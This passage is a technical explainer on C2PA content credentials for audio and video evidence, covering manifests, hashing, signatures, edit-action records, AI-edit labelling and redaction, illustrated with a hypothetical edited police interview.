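# Recording edit actions in content credentials for audio and video files

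## What a content credential is and how it is tied to a recording

A content credential is a signed record, attached to a media file, of where the file came from and what happened to it afterwards. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose specification covers video, audio, images and documents and is free to implement. Credentials are meant to preserve provenance, which C2PA (2025) defines as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. A camera or recording app can write a credential at the moment of capture, and an editing program can add another when it saves a changed version, but taking part is voluntary at every step.

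Suppose a detective records a ten-minute interview on a phone, but the file that reaches the court a year later is seven minutes long, with less hiss and a more even volume. The defence will want to know what was in the missing three minutes and whether the noise filter removed speech too. An audio examiner can look for traces of cutting in the shorter file, and the lawyers can question everyone who handled it. If the phone and the editing program both supported content credentials, the court would also have signed statements that each generated at the time, and the signatures would show whether anyone had altered those statements since.

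An explainer that C2PA publishes alongside the specification gives a hypothetical example of this sort of evidence. A human rights defender films police violence at a protest, and a human rights organisation checks the footage, removes information about the defender and passes the footage on. C2PA expects the credential to improve the chances that a court admits the footage.

C2PA released version 1.0 of the specification in December 2021, after gathering requirements from sources that included two earlier initiatives, the Project Origin Alliance and the Content Authenticity Initiative. The version history in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the text of version 2.3, describes version 2.0 (January 2024) as a significant departure. Before version 2.0, a credential could name the people and organisations involved, but since then the core standard has dealt with hardware and software and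 left personal identity to extensions. Version 2.1 (September 2024) addressed the security flaws publicly known at the time, and version 2.2 (May 2025) clarified the roles of the program that writes a credential and the party that signs it. Version 2.3 (December 2025) added live video and another audio format, Ogg Vorbis. When C2PA announced it, it promised users more specific detail about changes such as resizing and redaction. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026.

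### Hashes, signatures, certificates and time-stamps

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length. SHA2-256, one of the three functions that C2PA permits, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single letter or a ten-minute video. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single bit of a file produces a hash with no visible resemblance to the original. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. An examiner who has a reliable record of a recording's hash can therefore test a copy years later by computing the copy's hash and comparing the two.

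A person who alters the recording can also compute a new hash and replace the old one in the note. A digital signature prevents this. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys and keeps one secret. The signer computes a signature from the secret key and the data. Anyone with the other key, which is public, can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these data. This check is reliable only while the secret key stays secret.

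A public key is only a long number, so the examiner needs a certificate to learn whose it is. A certificate is a short document, signed by an issuer, stating that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The issuer may have a certificate from another issuer, and so on up to a "trust anchor", a certificate that the checking software accepts from the start. C2PA maintains a list of trust anchors for issuers that certify hardware and software. In the interview case, the certificates would ordinarily identify the phone and the editing program, but they would not show the court who was holding the phone.

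Certificates expire, and issuers sometimes revoke them, for example after the theft of a key. C2PA warns that a credential without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when either happens, which matters for a recording that may wait years for trial. To get a time-stamp, the signing program sends a hash of the finished signature to an independent service, called a time-stamping authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. A validator (software that checks manifests) can then establish that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. The time-stamp dates only the signature, so if someone recorded an interview in March and first signed the file in June, the time-stamp would give June. A program with no internet connection can record a "claimed time of signing" instead, but that time comes only from the program's own clock.

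### Building a manifest

C2PA's technical name for a single content credential is a manifest. The claim generator is the device or program that assembles the manifest, and the signer is whoever holds the certificate used to sign it. When the detective's phone finishes recording, it builds the first manifest, starting with the innermost part.

A content credential begins with assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. The c2pa.actions.v2 assertion lists what someone or something did to the file, with each step under a named action. The c2pa.metadata assertion can give details such as the make of the device and the location. Another assertion contains a hash of the recording, which C2PA calls a hard binding because it matches only this exact file.

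The phone then writes the claim, a kind of table of contents that lists each assertion's internal address and hash. The claim also names the claim generator, optionally with its version and operating system, and gives this version of the file a unique identifier. Last, the phone signs the claim. Because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the recording, the signature covers the assertions and the recording too. If someone edits an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they then change the claim to match, the signature becomes invalid.

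The claim sorts its assertions into two lists, created and gathered, and the difference matters greatly for evidence. The signer vouches for every created assertion. Gathered assertions reached the claim generator from elsewhere in the workflow, and C2PA does not attribute them to the signer; it gives the example of text that a person typed in. The signature protects both lists equally against later change. A note by the detective's assistant reading "noise reduction only, no speech removed" could therefore pass every cryptographic check even if the only support for it is the assistant's word. The hard binding must be a created assertion, but since version 2.3 the list of edits may be a gathered one. An expert should therefore check which kind of assertion it is before presenting it to a court as the signer's statement.

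Many cameras write a location into the file's ordinary metadata, outside the manifest. The hash may well cover those bytes, but under C2PA the signer is responsible for the location, or any other information outside the manifest, only if it also appears in a created assertion.

The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, and manifests are stored in a container called the manifest store. The last manifest in the store is the active one, and only its hash can be checked against the current file. When the editing program exports the seven-minute version, it adds its own manifest after the phone's. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends adding a manifest at significant events, such as creation or export, and otherwise as rarely as possible, because each one needs a signature and sometimes a connection to an online service. An editor may make forty changes in an afternoon and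 sign once at the end. The store therefore shows a series of saved versions, and a reader depends on the list of actions for the steps between them.

The store's location depends on the file format. MP4 and MOV files consist of labelled blocks of data called boxes. One near the start identifies the file type, one called "moov" serves as an index, and one or more called "mdat" contain the sound and picture. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* puts the store in a box of the general-purpose type "uuid", after the file-type box and before the index and the media. It uses this type rather than one named after C2PA because browsers built on Chromium stop playback when they encounter an unfamiliar box at the top level. In a WAV file, the store is a chunk labelled "C2PA" at the end. In an MP3, it is an "encapsulated object" in the ID3 tag, which also holds the song's title and artist. A store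 can also be kept outside the file, in an online repository, and a watermark or fingerprint (a soft binding) can help to find it.

### Matching a manifest to a long video

MP4, MOV and related formats have their own hard-binding assertion, the BMFF hash, named after the ISO Base Media File Format, the box structure they share. In the simple case, the program hashes every byte of the file except for a stated list of exclusions. That list must include the box that holds the manifest, because a hash cannot cover the place where it will be written. The example in the specification also excludes the file-type box and several boxes used for streaming and copy protection. The program adds each top-level box's position to the hashed data, so nobody can rearrange the boxes without detection.

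Inserting the manifest moves everything after it further down the file, so the positions listed in the file's index become wrong. A program can either reserve a large enough empty box beforehand, or calculate the finished manifest's exact size and correct the index before computing the hash.

If any protected byte later changes, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the credential, and the validator reports a mismatch. The mismatch does not show how large the change was or why it was made. Deleting a sentence causes a mismatch, but so does converting the recording to a smaller file with every word intact.

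One hash over the whole file is awkward for long recordings. A viewer who streams a two-hour hearing would have to download all of it before the player could check the first minute. The BMFF hash therefore allows a program to divide the media into pieces and hash each piece separately, then combine the results in a Merkle tree. To build one, the program takes the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair together, pairs up the results, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight pieces, writing H for the hash function and h3 for the hash of piece 3, the path from that piece to the root is:

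- h(3–4) = H(h3, h4)
- h(1–4) = H(h(1–2), h(3–4))
- root = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))

A player that has the signed root and has downloaded only piece 3 needs three extra hashes, h4, h(1–2) and h(5–8), to check that piece. In general, the number of extra hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces. The file stores these hashes in small auxiliary boxes.

The manifest may contain any one row of the tree. Each step down the tree doubles the number of hashes in the manifest, but each piece then needs one fewer extra hash. For a video in 1,024 pieces with 32-byte hashes, a manifest that contains only the root uses 32 bytes for the tree, but each piece needs ten extra hashes, or about 328,000 bytes across the file. If the manifest contains the bottom row instead, it uses about 33,000 bytes for the tree, and the pieces need no extra hashes. C2PA leaves the choice of row to the implementer. In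 streaming formats that store a video as many short fragments, each fragment is one piece, and each audio or video track has its own tree.

If someone overwrites a few bytes in place, only the piece containing them fails its hash check, which narrows an examiner's search. However, the pieces are stretches of data and need not line up with seconds or sentences. A cut also shifts everything after it, so later pieces fail too. WAV files use a simpler method, an ordered list of the file's chunks with hashes for them, and formats without such a structure use a hash over ranges of bytes.

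### Earlier files and later additions

The phone's hash does not match the seven-minute version, so the editing program writes a new manifest with a new hash. This manifest lists the phone's file as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an earlier file used to make the current one. An ingredient can have one of three relationships to the new file.

| Relationship | Meaning | Example from the interview |
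|---|---|---|
| parentOf | The new file is an edited, re-encoded or resized version of this one | The ten-minute recording from the phone |
| componentOf | This is one of several parts that make up the new file | A clip from a second camera in the room |
| inputTo | A computational process, such as an AI model, used this to create or change the new file | A sample of the witness's voice, given to a speech generator |

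The editing program has to validate the ingredient, record the result, and copy the ingredient's manifests into the new store, so the court's file can carry both the phone's manifest and the editor's. C2PA allows a user or a configuration setting to prevent this copying. A program may also accept an ingredient that fails validation, but it must then record the failure. Under C2PA, that record counts as an acknowledgement that someone saw the problem and went ahead.

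The new store does not normally contain the ten-minute recording, so a validator cannot test the old hash against the original sound and picture, as C2PA's explainer points out. The validator can still check that the phone's manifest is intact. If the police kept the original, an examiner can hash it and compare the result with that manifest. If they deleted it, the court has only the editing program's report that the recording matched the manifest on the day of import.

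The manifests described so far are standard manifests, each with exactly one hard binding. To add to the record without changing the recording, a person can use C2PA's update manifest, which has no hard binding of its own and points to exactly one parent. It can list only four kinds of action: opening the file, editing its metadata, publishing it, and removing a statement from an earlier manifest. It can also supply a time-stamp later, which would suit a phone that recorded the interview without a connection. In an MP4 file, the update manifest goes into a second box at the end, so none of the protected data has to move.

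### What a valid result means

C2PA defines three grades for a manifest. A manifest is Well-Formed if its contents follow the specification. A Well-Formed manifest is Valid if its signature verifies, nobody has changed it since signing, and the certificate was in force and unrevoked. A Valid manifest is Trusted if the certificate also traces back to a trust anchor that the validator accepts. The recording itself is a valid asset if the protected parts of the file match the active manifest and that manifest is at least Valid.

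Whether a manifest receives the top grade, Trusted, depends partly on the validator. Users can add trust anchors beyond C2PA's list, so one program may report a manifest as Trusted while another reports it only as Valid. A validator only has to support one version of the specification, and it may treat constructs it does not recognise as absent. An expert who reports a result to a court should therefore name the software, its version and the trust list.

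For the seven-minute interview, a valid and trusted result would show that the protected data have not changed since the editing program signed, and that the statements in the manifest are the ones it signed. It would not show that those statements are accurate or that the witness told the truth. One of C2PA's founding principles is that its specifications should not include judgments about whether provenance data are "good" or "bad", only about whether they belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. C2PA also says in its explainer that credentials do not show whether any content is true. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without a credential, since nobody is obliged to add one.

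The record may also have gaps that no check reveals. The explainer describes someone who crops a file in a program that doesn't support content credentials, then opens the result in one that does. The new manifest can be valid even though it doesn't record the crop. C2PA's position is that the new signer "implicitly attests" to it, so a viewer who trusts the signer can still trust the file. That may be enough for a news photograph backed by a reputable publisher, but it is weak assurance for a shortened interview when the signer is software that received a seven-minute file and had no way to detect that the original ran for ten.

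## How cuts, filters and inserted material are written down

The actions assertion in a manifest lists each edit under a name, such as c2pa.trimmed for a cut. An action can also include details such as the time of the edit, the program that made it and the part of the file it changed. If an editing program records a cut to an interview, a court can find it in this list.

Every standard manifest needs at least one actions assertion, and the first action must be either c2pa.created or c2pa.opened. Each manifest can have only one of these starting actions. A program writes c2pa.created when it creates a file from scratch, for example when a phone records a video or an AI model generates one. It writes c2pa.opened when it starts from an existing file, which it must list as a parentOf ingredient. For the detective's interview, the phone's manifest would start with c2pa.created and the editing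 program's with c2pa.opened.

The order of the remaining actions is less reliable. C2PA does not specify it in version 2.2 of the standard, and in its implementation guidance recommends chronological order but advises readers of the list not to depend on it. The order can matter to an audio examiner. If someone inserts synthetic speech into an interview and then runs noise reduction over the whole track, the filter may remove differences in background noise that would have revealed the insertion.

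The list comes in two formats. The older one, c2pa.actions, can describe the changed part of a file only in free text, while c2pa.actions.v2 can specify exact times and areas. Version 2.3 of the standard deprecated the older format, so programs that follow that version no longer write it, but an expert may still find it in older files.

### Names for edits to sound and video

Version 2.2 defines 26 current actions for general use and a separate set for fonts. The table lists the twelve that matter most for recordings, with C2PA's definitions in simpler words. C2PA uses "editorial" for changes to the substance of the content, not its encoding or technical quality.

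| Action | Meaning | Example from an interview |
|---|---|---|
| c2pa.trimmed | Removal of a stretch of time | Cutting 15 seconds of an answer |
| c2pa.deleted | Deletion of areas of the content | Erasing a name badge from the picture |
| c2pa.filtered | Change of appearance with filters or styles | Turning the picture black and white |
| c2pa.enhanced | Non-editorial improvement, such as noise reduction or sharpening | Reducing hiss |
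| c2pa.changedSpeed | Slower or faster playback of an audio or video track | Slowing down a mumbled answer |
| c2pa.dubbed | Change to the audio, usually to one or more tracks of a composite file | Replacing the witness's voice with an actor's |
| c2pa.translated | Change of language | Making an English version of a Polish interview |
| c2pa.edited | General editorial change | Anything without a more specific name |
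| c2pa.placed | Addition of a componentOf ingredient | Inserting a clip from a second camera |
| c2pa.removed | Removal of a componentOf ingredient | Taking that clip out again |
| c2pa.transcoded | Non-editorial conversion to another encoding, resolution or bitrate | Making a smaller copy |
| c2pa.unknown | A change that the claim generator cannot specify | A change that the program detected but could not identify |

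Some of these names are easy to misread. The action c2pa.removed refers only to the removal of an ingredient from an earlier version, though a lawyer might take it to mean that someone removed words from the recording. Similarly, c2pa.redacted refers to statements in the manifest, not to sound or picture.

The definitions also overlap. A cut in the middle of an interview fits c2pa.trimmed, because the definition covers any stretch of time. Editors, however, often use "trim" only for shortening the start or end of a clip. Another program might record the same cut as c2pa.deleted, or just c2pa.edited, so an investigator who searches files for c2pa.trimmed could miss many cuts.

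Edits to sound are harder to describe than edits to pictures. The definition of c2pa.filtered mentions only appearance, and version 2.2 has no action for a change in volume. Under C2PA's guidance, an audio editor that makes a passage quieter can use c2pa.edited or a custom action such as com.fabrikam.adjustedLevel, where the first part of the name identifies the company. C2PA recommends adding a description in either case. Without one, a c2pa.edited entry for a quieter passage looks the same as an entry for a replaced sentence.

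Version 2.3 added some actions for audio, along with others for proportional resizing, markup and watermarking, according to C2PA's version history. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4*, the source code of an open-source library for reading and writing credentials, refers developers to version 2.3 but defines ready-made names for only 17 actions. These include c2pa.edited and c2pa.transcoded but not c2pa.trimmed, c2pa.enhanced or c2pa.dubbed. Developers can still type any name by hand, including c2pa.trimmed for a cut, but the vaguer c2pa.edited is easier to use.

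### What an action can contain

In the version 2.2 format, the name is the only field that every action must have. Some actions need further fields, and one flag applies to the whole list.

| Field | Contents | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| action | The name of the action | Yes |
| when | The date and time of the edit | No |
| softwareAgent | The software or hardware that made the edit | No |
| description | Free text | No |
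| changes | The part of the file that the edit affected | No |
| digitalSourceType | A code for the origin of the material, such as a camera or an AI model | With c2pa.created |
| parameters | Details specific to the action, such as a link to an ingredient | With some actions, including c2pa.opened, c2pa.placed and c2pa.translated |
| allActionsIncluded | Whether the whole list is complete | No, but C2PA recommends it from version 2.3 |

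An entry that contains only the name c2pa.trimmed, with no position or length for the cut, is therefore acceptable.

C2PA describes the time in the "when" field as non-trusted. Unlike the signature's time-stamp, it comes from the program that wrote the list. If the clock on the detective's computer was a day slow, every edit would appear a day early, and the signature would still be valid.

The softwareAgent field can give a program's name, version and operating system. It is most useful when one program made the edit and another assembled the manifest, as with a noise-reduction plug-in inside a video editor. In version 2.0, C2PA removed the action's field for the person who made the edit.

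To save space, a program can put details that several actions share into a template. In one of C2PA's examples, a single template assigns the same software and source type to every action in the list. If an action has its own value for a field, that value replaces the template's. An expert who reads the raw list has to combine each action with its template, or an action may appear to lack details that the manifest contains.

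The parameters field must link c2pa.opened and c2pa.placed to their ingredients, and it must give the source and target languages for c2pa.translated. Programs can add their own parameters, but version 2.2 has no standard one for filter strength. Light noise reduction and a filter strong enough to damage quiet speech can therefore produce identical entries. The multipleInstances parameter shows whether the program performed the same action more than once with the same settings. If it is missing, one c2pa.trimmed entry may represent one cut or several.

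A claim generator can set the allActionsIncluded flag to true to declare that the list contains every action performed on the file. If the flag is false or missing, C2PA allows a reader to assume that unlisted actions took place. For the shortened interview, a list with one cut and no flag would not rule out a second cut.

The rules for this flag have become stricter. It was optional in version 2.2, and in version 2.3 C2PA recommended that every actions assertion declare it. For software following version 2.4, developers must set the flag to some value for the list to conform, according to a comment in Google's *actions assertion.proto* (2026), a file that defines the structure of these lists. A program can meet this requirement and still leave edits out by setting the flag to false.

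The flag also doesn't indicate how detailed the list is. A program could write c2pa.opened and c2pa.edited, set the flag to true, and be correct if "edited" covers everything that happened. A complete list may therefore be too vague to show whether the editor removed a cough or something the speaker said.

### Times, tracks and parts of the picture

The "changes" field records which part of a file was edited. It contains one or more regions of interest, C2PA's term for a stretch of time, an area of the picture, a track or some combination of these. If the field is missing, the extent of the edit is undefined, and developers should assume that anything might have changed, according to a comment in the open-source library. For example, a c2pa.enhanced action with no region could refer to a whole interview or to a single word.

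Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification defines how time ranges are written. Programs normally give times in seconds from the start of the media. A range includes its start time but not its end time, unless the program marks the end time as included. A range from 120 to 135 therefore stops just before 135 seconds, and another range can begin at 135 without overlapping it. If the start or end time is missing, the range extends to the beginning or end of the file.

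When a time falls between two video frames, C2PA recommends using the closest frame at or before that time. In a video with 25 frames a second, a new frame begins every 0.04 seconds, so an edit at 32.5 seconds would point to the frame that begins at 32.48. A program can count in frames instead, starting from zero, but C2PA recommends times for sound and video where possible.

Version 2.3 also allows a program to use clock time, such as 10:02:00 on a particular date. C2PA suggests this for news broadcasts and live events. The end time can remain undefined for live streams, since nobody yet knows when the recording will end.

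To mark part of the picture, a program can describe a rectangle, circle or polygon in pixels or percentages. Percentages still point to the same place after someone resizes the video. To mark one track, the program gives the track's identifier in the file, which might be 2 for the sound of an MP4 video. A region can combine a track with a time range to show, for instance, that an edit affected five seconds of sound but not the picture. C2PA does not define how viewing software should treat such combinations, although in its examples all the limits clearly apply together.

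Not every implementation has standard fields for this information. The action structure in Google's file has neither a "changes" nor a "when" field. A program that uses only this structure could record a cut, and perhaps give its position in a description or a custom parameter, but it would have no standard field for that position.

### How a record marks synthetic material

The digitalSourceType field distinguishes captured, edited and AI-generated material. Most of its codes come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for news media. These are the ones most relevant to an interview:

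| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A digital camera or recorder captured real life | The phone's original recording |
| humanEdits | A person changed the material with non-generative tools | A manual volume adjustment |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm that a person started or configured changed the material without altering its main content | Ordinary noise reduction |
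| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model created the material | A fully generated clip |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI changed or added to existing material | An AI replacement for one phrase |
| compositeCapture | A mix of real-life captures | Footage from two cameras |
| compositeSynthetic | A mix with at least one element from generative AI | Real footage with a generated clip added |

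Each action can have its own code, so one file can contain several codes. C2PA's blog post *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) presents this as a way to separate a human-made original from a later AI-assisted edit. The post introduced a white paper, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), which applies version 2.4 of the standard to the main types of AI editing. The paper is guidance, and the specification takes precedence over it.

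Suppose an editor uses an AI tool to generate a ten-second clip of the witness and inserts it into the interview. An editing program that follows the white paper would write c2pa.opened for the interview and c2pa.placed for the clip, with the clip as a componentOf ingredient. If the AI tool gave the clip its own manifest, the ingredient would link to it. If there is no manifest but the program knows that AI made the clip, it can record the source type on the ingredient with the trainedAlgorithmicMedia code. The ingredient must not have both a manifest link and a source type, because a validator would report a failure. The version 2.2 ingredient format had no field for this code.

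How inserted material is recorded depends on the information available to the editing program. C2PA gives the example of a program that calls an AI tool directly but receives no manifest in return. If the user instead imports an unlabelled clip from a folder, the program may have no way to detect that AI made it, and the clip's c2pa.placed entry could look the same as one for genuine footage.

AI can also replace a small part of an existing recording. In the white paper's audio example, AI replaced a vocal phrase between seconds 68 and 72. The region contains these two times, a name and a short description. C2PA recommends identifying the track as well, since most audio has several. In the video example, AI replaced a speaker's face from 32.5 to 47 seconds. The region combines this time range with a rectangle that starts 15% from the left and 5% from the top of the picture and covers 30%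 of its width and 45% of its height. Viewing software could use these figures to mark the altered face during those 14.5 seconds.

C2PA recommends recording the exact extent of an AI edit whenever the tool can supply it. Some tools do not work within clearly defined regions, so a program may omit the "changes" field without invalidating the record. Without that field, a viewer of an edited interview would know that AI changed something, but not which words or whose face.

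C2PA's own examples show how easily programs could use the source-type codes inconsistently. The white paper defines trainedAlgorithmicMedia as material that a model made without directly using existing media as its main input. Yet it uses this code in its example of an AI enhancement to an existing file, where compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia would fit the definitions better. The implementation guidance misspells the composite code, beginning it with "composited". The open-source library recognises only exact codes, so it would treat the misspelt one as an unknown type. An expert searching for AI edits should therefore read the source-type fields as well as filter for one code.

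Version 2.4 of the standard also provides the c2pa.ai-disclosure assertion, which does not appear in the contents of version 2.3. An action or ingredient links to this assertion, which describes the AI model. Only the model type is mandatory. Optional fields include the model's name, an identifier, a scientific domain and the level of human oversight (one example uses "prompt_guided"). The assertion could help an examiner identify which voice generator an editor used. To locate the synthetic speech, the examiner would need the region of interest.

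A program can also record the text prompt behind a generated phrase by listing it as an inputTo ingredient and embedding the text in the manifest, along with settings such as the random seed. For the interview, this might preserve the exact sentence that the editor asked the voice generator to speak. Including the prompt is optional, and C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information. There is no separate field for the words that the phrase replaced, but a program could put them in a description, much as one image example in the white paper mentions that the original showed a tree.

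### A 600-second interview, edited three ways

Suppose the detective's original interview is an MP4 video that lasts 600 seconds, with the sound on track 2. An editor makes three changes:

- a cut from second 120 to second 135
- noise reduction on the whole audio track
- an AI replacement for the phrase at seconds 300 to 304.

The cut makes the exported file 585 seconds long and moves everything after it 15 seconds earlier. The phrase is therefore at seconds 285 to 289 in the output. For a moment at source time t, the output time is:

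- t, if t is less than 120
- t − 15, if t is 135 or more
- nothing, if t is between 120 and 135, because the editor removed that part.

The list below shows what a careful editing program could write, but omits the hashes and shortens the links and source-type codes. The standard has no separate field for the choice of timeline, so the descriptions state it.

```
{
  "actions": [
    {
      "action": "c2pa.opened",
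      "parameters": { "ingredients": [ "original interview" ] }
    },
    {
      "action": "c2pa.trimmed",
      "when": "2026-06-02T10:05:00Z",
      "description": "Cut 15 seconds. Times refer to the source.",
      "changes": [ { "region": [
        { "type": "temporal",
          "time": { "type": "npt", "start": "120", "end": "135" } }
      ] } ]
    },
    {
      "action": "c2pa.enhanced",
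      "when": "2026-06-02T10:09:00Z",
      "digitalSourceType": "algorithmicallyEnhanced",
      "description": "Noise reduction on the whole audio track.",
      "changes": [ { "region": [
        { "type": "temporal", "time": { "type": "npt" } },
        { "type": "identified",
          "item": { "identifier": "track_id", "value": "2" } }
      ] } ]
    },
    {
      "action": "c2pa.edited",
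      "when": "2026-06-02T10:20:00Z",
      "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",
      "description": "AI replaced a phrase. Times refer to the output.",
      "changes": [ { "region": [
        { "type": "temporal",
          "time": { "type": "npt", "start": "285", "end": "289" } },
        { "type": "identified",
          "item": { "identifier": "track_id", "value": "2" } }
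      ] } ],
      "parameters": { "relatedAssertions": [ "c2pa.ai-disclosure" ] }
    }
  ],
  "allActionsIncluded": true
}
```

"npt" stands for Normal Play Time, which counts from the start of the media. The time range for the noise reduction has no start or end, so it covers the whole file. For the AI phrase, the program uses c2pa.edited, one of two actions that C2PA's guidance suggests when AI fills in part of an image. c2pa.dubbed would also have been possible. If the export changed the encoding or bitrate, the program would also need to add c2pa.transcoded for an allActionsIncluded value of true to be accurate.

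A defence lawyer would learn from this list that the editor removed 15 seconds and that the witness may never have spoken the phrase at 285 seconds. The lawyer would know which parts of the original to ask for, but not what the witness said there.

Under version 2.2, a program could describe the same three edits like this:

```
{
  "actions": [
    {
      "action": "c2pa.opened",
      "parameters": { "ingredients": [ "original interview" ] }
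    },
    { "action": "c2pa.edited" }
  ]
}
```

A manifest with this list can still be valid and trusted. A reader learns that the file came from the original interview and that someone made at least one editorial change. The list omits the cut, the noise reduction and the AI model. Since allActionsIncluded is missing, the file may also have changes that "edited" does not cover.

Under the newer documents, the program would record slightly more. To meet the requirement in Google's comment on version 2.4, it would have to add allActionsIncluded, but it could set the field to false. The white paper also calls for a source type on at least one action or ingredient after generative AI has changed a file, so adding compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia to the "edited" entry would be enough. The lawyer would then know that AI had changed something in the interview, but would have to search all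 585 seconds to find it.

### Source time or output time

The detailed list gives the cut in source time and the AI phrase in output time, and its descriptions make this clear. But descriptions are optional, and viewing software cannot easily interpret free text. Without a description, a reader has to guess which timeline the program used.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification defines ordinary times as relative to "the start of the media", but its rules for regions of interest do not specify whether this means the file before or after the edit. The actions chapter of version 2.2 and the 2026 white paper have no rule for this either.

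The examples differ on whether an edit's position refers to the source file or the output. C2PA suggests in the white paper that viewing software could draw an overlay on the parts that AI changed. The software has only the finished file, so these positions must refer to the output. In an example in version 2.3, some pages are removed from a PDF and their position in the document is recorded. Those pages no longer exist in the output, so their numbers make sense only in the source.

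The worked example uses source time for deletions and output time for other edits because that is a reasonable interpretation. But a program could use source time throughout, or record each position as it appeared on the editor's screen at the time of the edit. The screen would have shown 300 to 304 if the editor replaced the phrase before making the cut, and 285 to 289 if the editor replaced it afterwards. The order of the actions might resolve this, but C2PA does not guarantee the order, and the "when" field is optional.

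The table shows what happens when a reader guesses wrong and then looks for the edit in the 585-second output.

| Range in the record | What the program meant | What the reader assumes | Where the reader looks in the output | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, 120–135 | Source time | Output time | 120–135 | The witness's own words from source seconds 135–150 |
| AI phrase, 300–304 | Source time | Output time | 300–304 | The witness's own words from source seconds 315–319 |
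| AI phrase, 285–289 | Output time | Source time | 270–274 | The witness's own words from source seconds 285–289 |

Either error about the AI phrase leads the reader to treat genuine speech as synthetic and the synthetic phrase as genuine. The signature and hashes remain valid because nobody has changed the file or the record. The only obvious warning would be an impossible time, such as a range at 590 seconds in a file that lasts 585.

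The size of the error is the total length of the cuts before the phrase. After ten 15-second cuts, the reader would look two and a half minutes away from the right place. An inserted clip also shifts the timeline, delaying everything after it by the clip's length. If an editor slows the first minute to half speed, the rest of the interview starts a minute later.

Clock times can avoid the problem because later cuts do not change them. If the interview began at 10:00:00, the cut runs from 10:02:00 to 10:02:15, and the AI phrase replaced what the witness said from 10:05:00 to 10:05:04. However, the reader needs to know exactly when the recording began, and that usually depends on the phone's clock.

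Ingredients offer another solution. When an action uses only part of an ingredient, C2PA recommends that the ingredient assertion identify that part with its own region of interest. Such a range refers to the ingredient, so it must be in source time. An editing program could treat the interview as two pieces of the original and give each piece a position in both files:

| Piece | Position in the original | Position in the output |
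|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0–120 | 0–120 |
| After the cut | 135–600 | 120–585 |

The reader could then convert any time in one file to the corresponding time in the other. But the program would record two c2pa.placed actions and no c2pa.trimmed action, so a reader would discover the cut only by noticing that the seconds between 120 and 135 are missing.

If the record has none of this information, an examiner who has the original can compare it with the output around both possible positions to see where the speech differs. Without the original, the examiner should test both positions for signs of synthetic speech before telling a court which phrase the AI replaced.

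## Redacting the recording and redacting its record

Content redaction removes or masks part of a recording's sound or picture, for example by bleeping a name, blurring a face or cutting an answer. The Common Criteria's *PP-Module for Redaction Tools*, a set of security requirements for redaction software, describes redaction as selectively removing and replacing information before releasing it to people who should not see the original. C2PA's action c2pa.redacted instead records assertion redaction, which means that someone removed a statement from an earlier manifest, such as the location where a phone recorded an interview.

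A video may therefore have blurred faces but no c2pa.redacted entry, or have the entry with every frame intact. A lawyer who searches the list of edits for "redacted" would find entries for removed statements but none for bleeped audio or blurred images.

### Describing a bleep or a blur

C2PA once had a closer match for content redaction. A region of interest could have the role "c2pa.redacted", which meant that someone had redacted something in that area. C2PA has since deprecated the role field, and programs that follow version 2.3 must not write it. An editing program now has to combine a more general action with a region and, ideally, a description. By C2PA's definitions, these combinations would fit:

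| Content redaction | Action | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting an answer | c2pa.trimmed | Time range |
| Bleeping or muting a name | c2pa.edited | Time range and audio track |
| Disguising a voice throughout | c2pa.edited | Audio track |
| Blurring a face | c2pa.edited, c2pa.filtered or a custom action | Time range and area of the picture |
| Erasing a house number | c2pa.deleted | Time range and area of the picture |

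For a bleep, c2pa.edited is the safest choice because it covers editorial changes. Bleeping a neighbour's name may be harmless, but bleeping the attacker's name changes a witness's answer a great deal. For a blur, C2PA gives an example of a custom action, com.litware.blur, with its name translated into French. A person reading the list of actions would understand it at once, but software that looks only for standard names would not recognise it.

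Suppose the witness in the 600-second interview names a neighbour at 212.4 seconds, and a child walks past the window between seconds 40 and 52. An editor bleeps the name and blurs the child's face. A careful program could write:

```
{
  "action": "c2pa.edited",
  "description": "Replaced a name with a tone.",
  "changes": [ { "region": [
    { "type": "temporal",
      "time": { "type": "npt", "start": "212.4", "end": "213.1" } },
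    { "type": "identified",
      "item": { "identifier": "track_id", "value": "2" } }
  ] } ]
},
{
  "action": "c2pa.edited",
  "description": "Blurred a child's face.",
  "changes": [ { "region": [
    { "type": "temporal",
      "time": { "type": "npt", "start": "40", "end": "52" } },
    { "type": "spatial",
      "shape": { "type": "rectangle", "unit": "percent",
                 "origin": { "x": 60.0, "y": 10.0 },
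                 "width": 30.0, "height": 25.0 } }
  ] } ]
}
```

A bleep or a blur does not change the recording's length, so these times are the same in the original and the output unless the editor also makes a cut. The moving face is harder to describe because a rectangle stays in one place for its whole time range. The program can use one large rectangle that covers the child's entire path, which overstates the blurred area, or a series of smaller ones, each covering a shorter time. It can also mark everything outside a shape, which would suit a video where the editor blurred the whole room except the detective.

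The legal reason for a content redaction has to go into free text. One C2PA example marks a rectangle on a PDF page and adds a description that attributes the redaction to a request under the US Freedom of Information Act. A police force could record its reason the same way when it releases body-camera footage with blurred bystanders.

That record would exist only if the redaction program wrote a credential, so a court should also ask the police for the unredacted recording and the program's log or project file, if there is one.

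### Removing a statement from an earlier manifest

Suppose the detective interviewed the witness at home, and the phone stored the coordinates in its c2pa.metadata assertion. The police want to pass on the recording without the address. C2PA lets a program remove the assertion as follows:

1. The program finds the assertion's internal address, which combines the identifier of the phone's manifest with the assertion's label.
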